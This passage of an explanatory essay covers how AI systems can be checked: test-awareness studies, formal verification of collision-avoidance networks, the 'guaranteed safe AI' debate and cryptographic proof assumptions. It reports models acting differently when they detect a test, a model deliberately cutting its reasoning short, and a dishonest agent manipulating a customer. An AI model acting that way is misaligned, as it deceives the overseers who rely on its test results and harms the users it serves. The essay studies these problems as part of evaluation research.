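A good test can also mislead if the model behaves differently while taking it. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, because tests often have tidier wording and more contrived situations than real conversations.

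In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether language models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But the same year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the thought that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their tests. This suggests its ordinary test results were a little too favourable, though the evidence comes from one model and the suppression may have had other effects.

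Proofs could help catch a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. An auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of replies from ordinary use, much as investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. She would still need permission to read the replies and a way to judge which ones were harmful.

### Proving a property for every input

Some properties of neural networks can be written as formulas, and for these a proof can cover every input in a range instead of a sample.

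For example, a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 2 and calculates y = 3 − x + 2 × max(0, x − 1), where max(0, x − 1) means x − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose y must never fall below 2. Tests at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 give 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 3, all above 2, but they prove nothing about the numbers in between. A verifier instead splits the problem into two cases.

- If x is at most 1, the last part is zero and y = 3 − x. This is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 2.
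- If x is at least 1, then y = 3 − x + 2x − 2 = 1 + x. This is also lowest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

So y is at least 2 for all the infinitely many values of x. The four tests would have suggested a minimum of 2.5 because they missed the dip in the middle.

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford did this for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An experimental version used 45 small neural networks to replace about two gigabytes of tables. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from a hard left turn to "clear of conflict".

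Under one rule, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks to which the rule applied obey it for every input in that range. They also found an input for which one of the networks broke another rule.

Each network has 300 functions like the max in the example, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a 91-digit number. Their program, Reluplex, avoided checking them all by splitting a function into cases only when it had to, but some checks still took hours. Later programs are much faster. In a yearly competition that began in 2020, the best ones have settled nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within two minutes.

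The aircraft can still collide even if the network follows all the rules. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied whole encounters, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns and the network advises again. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found starting positions from which the network's advice led to a collision, which years of proofs about single pieces of advice hadn't ruled out.

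Rounding was a problem here too, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this assumption to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had reported as proven. A network that calculates only in whole numbers, like the ones in Sable's proofs, avoids this problem.

In 2024, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues combined cryptography with this kind of verification in FairProof, which lets a company prove that a small secret network treats similar people alike, within a stated range around a given person. The proof depends on a formula for "similar" and "alike", and other people might reasonably choose a different one.

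Collision avoidance networks are well suited to verification because they have a few inputs with physical meanings, and engineers can write down what a dangerous encounter looks like. Verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to one picture won't change its label. A general assistant has far more weights and takes free text as input, and verifying it requires a rule for what counts as a bad reply. Faster verifiers would help with the number of weights, but they wouldn't provide that rule.

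### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think engineers should aim for proofs anyway. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors proposed building AI systems around three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which results are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. One of the co-authors, Clark Barrett, had also worked on the ACAS Xu proofs.

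An AI system might set insulin doses for a patient whose blood sugar is 10 and must not fall below 4. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1.5 and 2.5. The largest safe dose is then (10 − 4) ÷ 2.5, or 2.4 units, and a verifier could prove that the system never gives more than that.

If one patient's blood sugar falls by 3 for each unit, a dose of 2.4 lowers it to 2.8, which is dangerous. The proof is still correct, but the world model was wrong about this patient. Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argued that proofs apply to models of the world, not to the world itself, and that nobody has accurate enough models of things like the human body or society. He also argued that people would have to keep inspecting a physical system to check that it still matched its description.

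Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be imperfect, so it can account for uncertainty and give probabilities. In the example, the engineers could assume that a unit might lower blood sugar by as much as 3, which reduces the largest allowed dose to 2 units. But if they allowed for a drop of 10, the largest dose would be 0.6 units, which would do little for most patients. Engineers can also have the system switch to a simple backup when its measurements don't fit the model, though this works only if the measurements reveal the problem in time.

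The specification is the harder part for a general assistant. The insulin rule is a number that doctors already use, but nobody has a comparable number for judging whether advice about a divorce was manipulative. Supporters of the approach mostly suggest starting with narrower systems such as power grids, medical devices and software, where engineers already write specifications. That is sensible for those systems, but it doesn't settle what to do about the chatbots and agents people use now.

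Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme built on these ideas and chose Dalrymple to lead it. The clearest progress since then has been in proofs about software. In 2025, a group that included Max Tegmark, another of the 17 co-authors, published 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 27% in Lean.

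Song's system for proving AI replies is a more recent example. He worked alone, and his system comes with 28 modules of computer-checked mathematics containing 696 definitions and results. A few years earlier, that would have been a large project for a team. But the mathematics concerns the system for checking a model's replies, and he lists a model that deliberately cuts its own reasoning short among the things the system doesn't cover.

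If AI makes proofs easier to produce, mistakes in the specification will matter more. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three computer systems that came with formal proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, all outside the parts that the proofs covered. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about surrounding software, errors in specifications and the verification tools. With ordinary software, programmers could at least agree afterwards that these were bugs.

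### Assumptions in cryptographic proofs

Cryptographers also rely on things they haven't proved. The tool that South and colleagues used, ezkl, needs a set of public numbers that somebody calculates from a secret number. Anyone who kept the secret could make a convincing proof of a false test score. To prevent this, many people create the public numbers together, each adding a secret, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys theirs. The method also depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this for a bank audit because they expect the result to matter for only five to ten years.

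Sable doesn't need a shared secret, but in the security analysis, Solberg treats the hash function as if it gave perfectly random results, which no real function does. Song labels each claim in his paper as resting on a proof, a measurement or an assumption, or as still unproven. The security of the whole system depends on claims of all four kinds.

A secure company is no easier to define than a safe model. Cryptographers have precise definitions for particular parts of a system, such as its encryption, but the rest depends on people, buildings and software that no definition covers. At SolarWinds, the digital signatures worked as designed, and the intruders got in by another route.

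So the contrast with AI is partly one of degree. It is clearest after something goes wrong, because people shown a disputed reply from an AI model may not even agree that it was a failure.

Engineers can narrow the gap by writing rules about actions instead of consequences. A bank could let an AI agent make payments of up to £100, and only to accounts the customer has approved. An ordinary program could check each payment before it goes out, without relying on the model, and the bank could prove to a regulator that the program was running. The rule would limit what a faulty or dishonest agent could take directly, but the agent could still persuade the customer to send the money himself.
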